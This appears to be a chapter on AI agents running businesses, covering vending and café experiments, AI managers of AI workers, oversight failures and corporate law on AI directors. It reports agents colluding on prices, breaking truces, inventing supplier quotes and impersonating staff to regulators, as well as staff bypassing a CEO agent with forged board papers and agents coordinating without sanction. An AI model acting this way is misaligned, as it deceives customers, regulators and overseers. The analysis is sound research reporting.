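The models did much better against scripts in Wang, Gao and colleagues' *FM-Bench* (2026), in which each agent manages a football club for 20 simulated years. The agent trades players, negotiates wages, invests in young talent and answers to a board that can fire it. All 15 models reached the end in all three runs, while simple scripts failed in seven of nine runs. Fable 5 came first with an average score of 90.94, close to the 95.54 of a script that could read the players' hidden abilities. Of six people who played for the first time, four failed before the end, and the best finished at the bottom of the models' ranking.

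The results probably differ from CEO-Bench's partly because of how the researchers made the fixed rules. A fixed rule can do well if someone has searched for good settings in the same kind of market. FM-Bench's market is also harder for a fixed rule because the seller's secret asking price rises after each rejected bid. The models handled this badly too, typically making 30 offers for each player they signed. The human result shows little about how experienced managers would do, since the six people tested were beginners.

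### Vending machines and price agreements

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 simulates a much smaller business, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a year. The agent chooses the stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and deals with late deliveries. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism. The Japanese site TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,181.87 by July.

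Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers in the simulation and can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. An agent that is good at persuading other language models may therefore score better than it would in a real wholesale market.

In the Arena version, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's balance as $11,182, but that figure matches its average from the runs without competitors.

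The agents soon tried to fix prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could expect to win every customer who bought the cheapest bottle.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports, citing a post by Andon Labs, that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It once noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against the practice, but later proposed similar arrangements.

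Some models behave this way less than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and made less money. Andon Labs found no cases of the deception it had seen in those models. Some of that behaviour returned with Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a price agreement in the Arena. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs.

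The case of Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that honesty costs money. The model also did worse than its predecessors on Blueprint-Bench 2, a spatial reasoning test that offers no chance to cheat anyone, so it may just have been less capable at some tasks. The Arena also makes misconduct look more profitable than it would be for a real company, because its score counts only the bank balance. If Larch Coffee took part in a cartel, it could earn extra money for a year and then lose far more to fines and legal fees.

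### The café in Stockholm

A real shop can expose problems, such as exploding eggs, that the designers of a simulation like Vending-Bench never thought of.

Andon Labs signed a lease on a café in Stockholm, then gave an AI agent named Mona the lease, some starting capital and the job of running the café profitably. The café opened in mid-April 2026. Hanna Petersson, who works on the company's technical team, told AFP that the aim was to find out what ethical questions arise when, for example, an AI employs people (The Express Tribune, 2026).

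Mona did much of the office work well, while humans made and served the coffee. It arranged the utilities and permits efficiently, according to PC Gamer. To find a barista, the agent posted job listings, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without a human decision, according to Fortune (2026).

Its ordering was much worse. In the first week, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. After fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying these purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). PC Gamer adds that Mona sometimes ordered far too much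 bread and sometimes none, so on some days the café had no sandwiches. Mona also often messaged the baristas when they were off duty.

Mona's most serious error was impersonating two employees in e-mails to city regulators, which PYMNTS reported in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. False e-mails to a public authority could cause trouble for the company and for the two employees, who may not know about them. They are also harder for staff to notice than a surplus of tomatoes, which is visible on the shelves and wastes only a little money.

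The café took 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in two weeks. That is about $330 a day to cover the rent, the ingredients and the baristas' wages, though PYMNTS describes it as a boom. In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported weaker results, with total sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left of the original budget. Some customers presumably came because an AI ran the café, and an ordinary café could not count on them.

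By June, Andon Labs had replaced Google's Gemini, the model behind Mona, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though the café's manager kept the same name. Grzelczak, who works at the café, thought the company wanted to compare how the two models would run it, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). In the terms used for Larch Coffee, Mona had much of the practical power to decide, but Andon Labs had the power to remove the decider and used it.

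The new version still had problems. It mishandled a booking for 150 people and gave up a game of chess because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate. But it agreed to stop making sandwiches in advance after he explained that they were going bad before anyone bought them. Corrections like that make the café's results hard to interpret, because the staff fix some mistakes that would count against the AI if it were tested alone.

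### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs gave its San Francisco agent, Luna, $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, deals with suppliers and hires the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the store as a home goods boutique where human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

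Luna hired two full-time workers, but their formal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. According to Fortune, the company says that, at least for now, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Luna could not legally be anyone's employer. The arrangement protects the workers from some of Luna's errors, such as scheduling nobody to work one day. But it also means that the shop, unlike most small businesses, has a backer that will pay the wages even if sales don't cover them.

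The shop had made no profit when the New York Times visited. According to Shop! Association, a retail trade body, the newspaper described a $28 mug, a $10 bar of soap and a handful of pistachios for $14. The goods had no price tags because the founders wanted customers to talk to the AI, so customers had to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna what each item cost. Either Luna's prices or the founders' telephone could have put customers off buying, and no one can tell which from the shop's accounts.

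In a simulation, researchers can run the same year again with one thing changed. Andon Labs has only one San Francisco shop, but it could put price tags on the shelves in alternate weeks and compare the sales. It could also charge Luna for every hour that its human staff spend helping. In 2025, the company charged the AI agents that managed its seven office vending machines a similar fee for any help they requested with ordering and restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*.

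## AI managers supervising AI workers

Mona and Luna, the AI agents that run Andon Labs' café and shop, answer to people. A business can also put another AI agent between the people and the worker agent, to direct its work and check its decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2025 with a shop in its own offices. The shop began to make money, but probably not because of the AI supervisor.

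### What counts as supervision

Larch Coffee's three worker agents have separate jobs, but none supervises the others. The agent that answers customers can pass on a complaint that the coffee tastes sour, but it cannot make the buying agent change supplier.

An AI agent *supervises* another if it sets that agent's goals, approves or refuses its proposals, and can correct its work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a tree in which authority passes down, results pass up, and a worker that cannot solve a problem refers it to its manager.

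Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, isolated a manager's power to correct workers by building two teams of five AI agents with the same jobs and tools. In one team the manager could reject a worker's output and require the worker to revise it, while in the other the manager could only comment.

The manager's instruction was only text that the software added to what the worker read. Nothing would have happened to a worker that ignored it, so any obedience came from the way language models respond to instructions. A business can make supervision firmer by building it into the software. For example, if Larch's buying agent cannot pay for a purchase above $500 until the AI manager releases the money, the manager can block such a purchase even if the agent ignores its instructions.

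### Project Vend with a single agent

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. A single AI agent called Claudius ran it for about a month. Claudius was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also e-mail Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesalers.

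Claudius was good at finding suppliers, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted. It adopted a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders, and it refused to explain how to make harmful substances.

Claudius was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

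Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. On a $3 drink that cost the shop $2.40, this discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

On the night of 31 March, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what caused this behavior.

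Anthropic concluded that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests, and that Claudius lacked the tools a shopkeeper needs. It thought both problems were fixable and wrote that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

### Seymour Cash and Clothius

For phase two, Anthropic ran Claudius on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes the new tools. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. It still had to ask a human before buying anything.

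Claudius also got a boss, an AI agent named Seymour Cash with the title of CEO. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on Slack. Seymour announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. It made an arithmetic error in one message, which listed a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small.

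After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Yet when Claudius asked to go easy on a customer, Seymour usually agreed. It approved about 89% of these requests and refused the rest, which numbered more than a hundred. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost a shop more than the discounts they replace. For example, 20% off a $10 T-shirt costs the shop $2, whereas a full refund costs $10.

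Discounts fell sharply even though the boss approved nearly everything. Having to ask may have been enough to make Claudius offer fewer. But Anthropic also says that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts and that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Seymour and Claudius sometimes talked about things other than business. Anthropic's staff would wake up to find that the two agents had exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. More forceful instructions eventually stopped this.

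The other newcomer, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Many of its products made a decent profit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* puts the margin on the stress balls above 40%, although hats with the shop's own brand sold at a 50% loss. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought.

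By October the business was making a profit every week, according to The Decoder. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. It quoted higher prices and longer delivery times as a result, but both became realistic. Anthropic also thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius to sell food and drink. Anthropic concludes that Seymour "wasn't much help" and may have been a hindrance.

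That ranking is plausible, but it rests on judgement because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and staff in the same period. Anthropic had machines in three cities, so it could have run those in one city without a CEO for a month and compared the profits.

People also helped throughout, delivering the goods, stacking the shelves and, according to Anthropic, getting the agents out of several awkward situations with customers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) nevertheless describes the premise as a business that an AI agent runs with no human input.

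### Agents that cannot tell who is in charge

One of those situations began with a vote on a name for the new CEO agent. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. The humans overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

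Claudius was also unsure of its own powers. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it offered that employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire, it answered that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway.

Anthropic then lent a vending machine to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters tried both the single-agent set-up and the one with a CEO. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the trial. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) describes her lesson as a warning to anyone who doesn't want to lose a lot of money. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and the team shut the experiment down after three weeks.

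In Stern's report for the Journal, the staff bypassed the CEO agent, Seymour, with forged board papers that suspended its authority. Once the agents accepted the papers, the staff did not need to persuade Seymour that a discount was a good idea.

A forger could try the same thing on a human chief executive. If Dev received minutes saying that Larch's board had suspended him, he would phone Chloe to check. An agent whose only contact with its board is through messages and documents may have no other way to check, and a forged document reaches it in the same form as a real one. Larch could protect its AI manager by keeping the list of who may approve what in a system that only the directors can change. Forged minutes would then not change the agents' permissions, even if the agents believed them.

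The journalists were trying to break the system, so their three weeks with it are poor evidence of what ordinary customers would do, though better evidence of what happens when a few customers are dishonest and the others hear about it.

### How a chain loses its owner's intent

A chain can do something its owner never wanted even if nobody forges anything. Economists call the underlying difficulty the *principal–agent problem*. A principal relies on an agent who knows things the principal does not, and whose aims may differ. Economists use these words more loosely than lawyers do, so in their sense an AI system can be an agent. The problem repeats at every link in the chain, because the AI manager is the board's agent and the workers' principal.

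With human agents, the difference in aims usually comes from self-interest. Dev might prefer a bigger office to a bigger dividend. With Claudius, it came from training, which had left it with a tendency to please whoever was talking to it, usually a customer. Seymour had the same training but was talking to Claudius, so it tended to please Claudius.

Instructions can also lose part of their meaning on the way down. Suppose Ana tells the board to save money without making the coffee worse. The board asks the AI manager to improve margins, and the manager tells the buying agent to cut the cost of beans by 10%. The buying agent finds cheaper beans that have been in a warehouse for a year. It has followed its instruction exactly, but Ana's condition about quality never reached it.

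In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an experiment. They gave the same business problems to single AI agents and to teams running on the same model. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who e-mailed one another and produced a joint proposal. Ten problems came from real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow and raise its profit margins. This problem was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had similar goals and later paid $335 million to settle accusations of discriminatory lending. Another model scored each proposal for business value and, on a scale of 1 to 7, for how well it followed the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to observe.

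The teams did better than single agents on business value and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher on average. Part of that gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who scored 74 proposals also found a gap.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. Specialists worked on narrow parts of the problem and dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole. And when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped e-mailing them and carried on, whereas a refusal by an agent working alone would have ended the job. Adding a review step did not close the gap.

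Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the size of the gap does not apply to a coffee company's everyday work. They also don't claim that every model behaves this way. But the result undermines the assumption that agents that behave well individually will also behave well as a team.

Information also gets lost on its way from workers to managers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had an AI manager plan software repairs using only written reports from a worker that could see the code. The reports left out a detail that one repair needed, so the manager's plan lacked it too. The repair succeeded in a run where the worker happened to add the detail, and failed in another run with identical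 settings where the worker didn't.

Giving managers direct access to the code did not solve this. In Liu's tests, managers with that access tended to read a file and declare that someone had already fixed the fault. They succeeded at no more than one of five tasks, while managers that had to rely on reports succeeded at two or three, though five tasks is a very small set.

A supervisor may also miss what its workers arrange among themselves. METR, which evaluates AI systems, documented large-scale unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI's agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

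### Supervisors with the same blind spots

An employee at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour supported the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price moved. US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Neither agent noticed that the contract was illegal, and the plan went ahead until another employee told them about the law. Anthropic says it makes sense that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, because both ran on the same underlying model.

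An AI supervisor catches fewer of a worker agent's errors when the two share blind spots. Suppose a worker receives 100 requests that it ought to refuse and wrongly passes 30 of them to its supervisor. If the supervisor's errors are independent of the worker's and it catches half of all bad requests, 15 get through. If it has the same blind spots as the worker, all 30 get through. If it misses 20 of the 30 for the same reasons the worker did and catches half of the other ten, 25 get through.

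If the owner tested each supervisor separately on all 100 bad requests, the independent one would stop 50 and the one with the worker's blind spots would stop 70. The owner would probably choose the second, which is the wrong choice because it adds nothing to the worker's own checks.

The evidence is mixed on whether buying the supervisor from a different company makes it less likely to share the workers' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, make more similar errors than other pairs do, which favours mixing suppliers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which looks at AI systems judging other systems' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The results may both be right, since the first comes from multiple-choice questions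 and the second from choices between answers.

Using a different type of AI system to check the work may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another kind of AI judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

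In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + 2*r*)/3 times that of one forecaster. Consulting three forecasters instead of one therefore cuts the variance by 53% when *r* is 0.2, but by only 15% when *r* is 0.77. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but if more capable models make more similar errors, newer models' errors may be no less correlated.

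A check that requires no judgement avoids much of this. For example, Claudius's new inventory showed the purchase price of every cube, which was the same whichever model read it.

### Hierarchies against single agents and flat teams

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran the broadest comparison, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, both alone and in four kinds of team. They gave each arrangement the same tools and a matched amount of computing. The table gives average success rates for a single agent, a team of agents that discuss the task as equals, and a team directed by a coordinating agent.

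| Task | Single agent | Team of equals | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft, a video game | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

A coordinated team of AI agents raised success in financial analysis by 80.8% relative to a single agent, because several agents could research different parts of a question at once. On crafting tasks in Minecraft, the team had half the single agent's success. The single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. The team split the task into separate jobs for finding the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting was necessary, and used its limited computing on messages between agents.

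In finance, the team of equals did almost as well as the team with a coordinator, so most of the gain came from dividing the work rather than from supervision. On the other three tasks, the team of equals did better. Supervision looks more useful when compared with a third arrangement, in which the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. That team's success rate fell by 70% in Minecraft and by 35% in web research. Nobody checked the agents' work, so their mistakes went straight into the final answer.

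Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, the case for using teams on any given task weakens as models improve. But their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance. The best models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest.

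A manager is more clearly worth having if it is more capable than its worker. Liu tested this on 200 real software faults. GPT-5-mini, a cheap model, fixed 51% of them alone and 62% under the direction of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that fixed 60% by itself. As a manager, Sonnet read and wrote about a fifth as much text as it did when working alone, but the two models together read and wrote more than twice as much as Sonnet alone. When GPT-5-mini managed another copy of itself, the pair fixed 21 of 50 faults, against 22 for a single copy. That difference is too small to prove that the manager did harm, but the manager showed no benefit, and the pair read and wrote about five times as much text as the single copy.

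Liu also tried a manager that only reviewed finished work. This raised the success rate from 51% to 53%, so nearly all of the benefit came from telling the worker what to investigate and how to make the repair. Seymour set sales targets and ruled on requests but gave little such direction, and it was no more capable than the agent it managed.

Reviewing can even make work worse. Agachan and colleagues had their two teams write business reports about 43 laptops. The team whose manager could demand revisions used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and its reports scored slightly lower for usefulness, at 4.62 out of 5 against 4.72. Its first drafts were as good as the other team's reports. After a demand for revision, the writing agent typically kept 88% of its draft and added qualifications, so the final reports had 53% more words such as "may" and "could". The scores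 came from AI judges, and two human raters who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed with each other, so the loss of quality is less certain than the increases in hedging and token use.

In that experiment the manager usually had no clear errors to correct, because both teams got the laptops' specifications right almost every time. Agachan and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagree. Hierarchies have done well on questions with short answers that a manager can check, while flat teams have done well on open-ended questions. The result may not apply to human workers, since the paper cites an experiment in which an AI manager improved a human team's performance.

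The shape of a hierarchy also seems to matter. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), human-designed hierarchies of AI agents had the fewest levels and the most even structure, and performed best. Hierarchies that a language model designed without criticism were deeper, more lopsided and less successful. The human designs may also have been better in other ways, so this does not prove that depth caused the difference.

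Agachan and colleagues recommend that a failed check, not a manager's opinion, should trigger a revision. Larch's buying agent, which once ordered 1,000 kilos of beans instead of 100, needs very little such supervision. A rule that holds any order more than twice the size of the last one would have stopped that order, and Dev could have written it in an afternoon.

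## What the law says about who may direct a company

Steve-001, Mona and Seymour Cash all worked for companies headed by humans, partly because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot hold any office that directs a company. A company is a legal person and can hold many of these offices in another company. A business that wants an AI in charge therefore has to appoint a legal person to the office and let the AI make the decisions. How easy this is depends on whether the law requires that legal person to be human.

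### Companies in charge of other companies

American corporations once generally needed a legislature's special permission to own shares in one another. New Jersey gave its corporations a general power to do so in the late 1880s, and other states copied it. Holding companies are now ordinary, and a large business may consist of hundreds of companies arranged in layers.

A holding company chooses the directors of its subsidiary, but it doesn't need to hold an office there itself. In the UK it could also be a *corporate director*, a company with a seat and a vote on another company's board. France allows this too, but the company must name a human as its permanent representative, who has the same duties and liabilities as any other director.

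Many investment funds are limited partnerships. The *general partner* runs the partnership and is liable for all its debts, while the limited partners normally risk only the money they put in. Few people want that liability, so the general partner is usually a company with few assets, whose directors or managers make the fund's decisions. Similarly, an LLC can appoint a second LLC as its manager, and the second can appoint a third.

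### Where a human is compulsory

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person. A corporation's certificate of incorporation can give the board's powers to someone else, but the Delaware statute requires a "person or persons", which excludes a program. Many other US states follow a model statute under which directors must be "individuals", meaning humans.

Delaware's rules for LLCs are much freer. A manager must be a "person", but the definition includes corporations, partnerships, trusts and other LLCs, and none of the managers has to be human. The members can agree that the manager will owe them no duties of loyalty or care, but they cannot give up the contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing.

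British law allows a company to have other companies as directors, but since October 2008 at least one director has had to be a natural person. Before then, a private company's directors could all be other companies. In 2015 Parliament voted to ban corporate directors, with exceptions for ministers to define, but ten years later ministers had still not brought the ban into force.

Suppose Ana wants a program to run Larch. If Larch is a Delaware corporation, it needs at least one human director, who could adopt every recommendation the program makes but would still owe a director's duties. If Larch is a Delaware LLC, Ana can name a second LLC, Larch Management, as its manager and require it, in its own LLC agreement, to follow the program. The coffee business then has no human manager, but Ana still owns Larch Management. Adding more LLCs would put more companies between her and Larch, but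 she would remain the owner at the end of the chain unless a company had no members or the companies owned each other.

If Larch is British, Ana could appoint Chloe and two Delaware LLCs as directors, with both LLCs voting as the program recommends. The LLCs could outvote Chloe two to one, so the program's recommendations would always pass, and Larch would still have the human director it needs. Chloe would have some leverage, because she owes the company her independent judgement, and if she resigned, Larch would be in breach of the rule until it found another human director.

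That leverage matters little if the human director pays no attention. In the 1990s, residents of the small Channel Island of Sark earned fees by lending their names as directors. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court disqualified one of them, who had been a director of more than a thousand companies. Nobody can supervise that many companies, so someone else was evidently deciding what they did. A firm that wanted an AI in charge could use a director like that. The AI would then have practical power but no legal right to it, and the director would be in breach of duty.

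### The people behind a corporate manager

In 1989 a buyer paid about $72.6 million for the assets of USACafes, a Delaware limited partnership in the restaurant business. Its general partner was a corporation owned by the brothers Sam and Charles Wyly, who sat on its board. Investors in the partnership sued, alleging that the price was too low because the buyer had arranged side payments of $15 million to $17 million for the general partner's directors.

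The directors argued that they owed no duty of loyalty to the partnership or its investors. They said they owed duties only to the general partner, which in turn owed duties to the partnership. The investors could have sued the general partner, but the side payments had gone to the people who controlled it.

Chancellor William Allen rejected the argument in *In re USACafes* (1991). He reasoned that someone who controls another person's property may not use that control to enrich himself at the owner's expense, even if he exercises it through a corporation. Because the case was at an early stage, he decided only that the investors could pursue their claim, not how far such duties extend. Delaware judges have since applied the principle to people who control the company that manages an LLC.

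In *HMRC v Holland* (2010), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that Mr Holland was not a director of 42 companies, although he had made their decisions. The companies' only director was another company, and the court held that he had made the decisions as a director of that company. The 42 companies had paid unlawful dividends, and the tax authority wanted him to repay the money as if he had been their director.

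The rule in USACafes would apply to Ana if she used Larch Management to sell Larch's kiosks cheaply to another business of hers, even if a program had drawn up the deal. The rule would be much less useful if the program sold them cheaply to a stranger by mistake, because nobody would have used control of the kiosks for personal gain and the program itself owes no duties.

### Registers of who is really in control

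A court can hold the people behind a company liable only if someone knows whom to sue. Governments have therefore created registers of *beneficial owners*, the humans who ultimately own or control a company. Since 2016, British companies have had to identify people with "significant control", for example those who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who can appoint most of the directors.

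The US Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had "substantial control" over it, including senior officers and people with substantial influence over important decisions. Reporting began in January 2024, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there subject to the requirement.

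A Delaware LLC's founding certificate does not have to name its members or managers. A supplier who discovers that Larch Management manages Larch may find no public record that leads to Ana. Her bank will probably know she is involved, since US banks normally ask a company opening an account to name its large owners and one human who controls it.

Even a complete register would not show that a program was running a business. Under the US rules, only an individual could be a beneficial owner, and the Treasury expected every company to have at least one individual with substantial control. Before 2025, Larch could have correctly reported Ana and Dev as its beneficial owners while a program decided every price and shift. A register helps a creditor find someone to hold responsible, even if that person is not making the decisions.

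### Watson's argument from history

Some scholars think an AI board would be a smaller change than it sounds. In *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, Watson (2021) argues that the business corporation has been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century.

Companies became legally separate from their investors before they had permanent funds of their own. In 1568 Elizabeth I's charter for a mining company, the Mines Royal, turned a list of named individuals into "one body politic" that would exist for ever. The English East India Company at first raised different funds for different voyages, and each fund ended when its voyages did. In 1657 a new charter gave the company a permanent fund. The directors controlled it, and the stockholders could no longer overrule their decisions. In Watson's view, the board's job from then on was to look after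 the fund rather than to obey the people who had paid into it.

The separation has sometimes narrowed. Mid-Victorian lawyers treated the new registered companies much like partnerships, and in a firm like Larch the main owner may also be a director. But Watson thinks the long-run trend is towards separation, because companies whose boards can ignore the short-term wishes of current shareholders tend to grow.

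Watson also doubts that human directors bring much conscience to the job. They owe duties to the company, feel pressure to make profits, and know only part of what goes on. People also behave differently inside organisations. Corporate wrongs often come from a failure to set up proper systems, so a director may never have to choose between right and wrong. She concludes that replacing human directors with AI would be "an incremental change" that neither reduces nor increases the potential for harm.

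Watson's history shows a trend towards greater distance between a company's owners and its decisions, but humans made those decisions throughout. In 1657 the stockholders lost control to a committee of other humans, who had to swear an oath to act in the stockholders' interests. *Salomon* separated a company from its owner in law, but Mr Salomon went on running the business. The trend is therefore little evidence of what would happen if humans stopped making the decisions. Florian Möslein, a legal scholar whom Watson cites, notes that putting an autonomous AI on a board would require new rules for appointing directors.

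It matters that the decision-makers are human because they have something to lose. According to AI Frontiers, companies respond to the threat of punishment because the people inside them fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) defends the bans on similar grounds, arguing that every corporation has natural persons behind it who have duties and whom a court can hold liable.

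If skipping inspections of the boiler in Larch's kiosk saves $8,000 a year and creates a 1-in-50 chance of a $500,000 injury, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. But Larch has only $120,000, so its own expected loss is $2,400, and a program that maximises Larch's profits will skip the inspections. A human director could make the same calculation, but she would also have to consider that a court might hold her personally liable for ignoring a known danger.

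Watson could fairly reply that directors rarely pay out of their own pockets, and that human boards have skipped many inspections. But the threat of having to pay doesn't need to work every time to be useful. In a later post for Oxford Law Blogs, she accepts that a human board may have a conscience that an AI board lacks, though not one that works like an individual's.

Watson's own remedy is to make shareholders liable for the wrongs companies commit. If Ana had to pay whatever Larch could not, and had the savings to do so, she and Larch would together bear the full $10,000, and a program that served her interests would pay for the inspections. Watson and her critics therefore both want a human to have something to lose when a company does wrong, but for Watson that human can be an owner who makes none of the decisions. Her remedy fails if the company has no owner, or has one who cannot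 pay.

### State laws against AI personhood and AI directors

Several US states have tried to settle the matter by statute. Some of the measures deny AI systems legal personhood, and others would also bar them from holding office in a company.

| State | Measure | What it rules out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law | Personhood | In force |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | Personhood | In force |
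| Utah | 2024 law | Personhood | In force, with a court challenge pending in June |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Personhood | Signed in April 2026 |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Personhood and company office | In committee, with no vote |
| Missouri | HB 1462 | Personhood and company office | Lapsed in 2025 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Personhood | Passed the House in March 2026 but not enacted |

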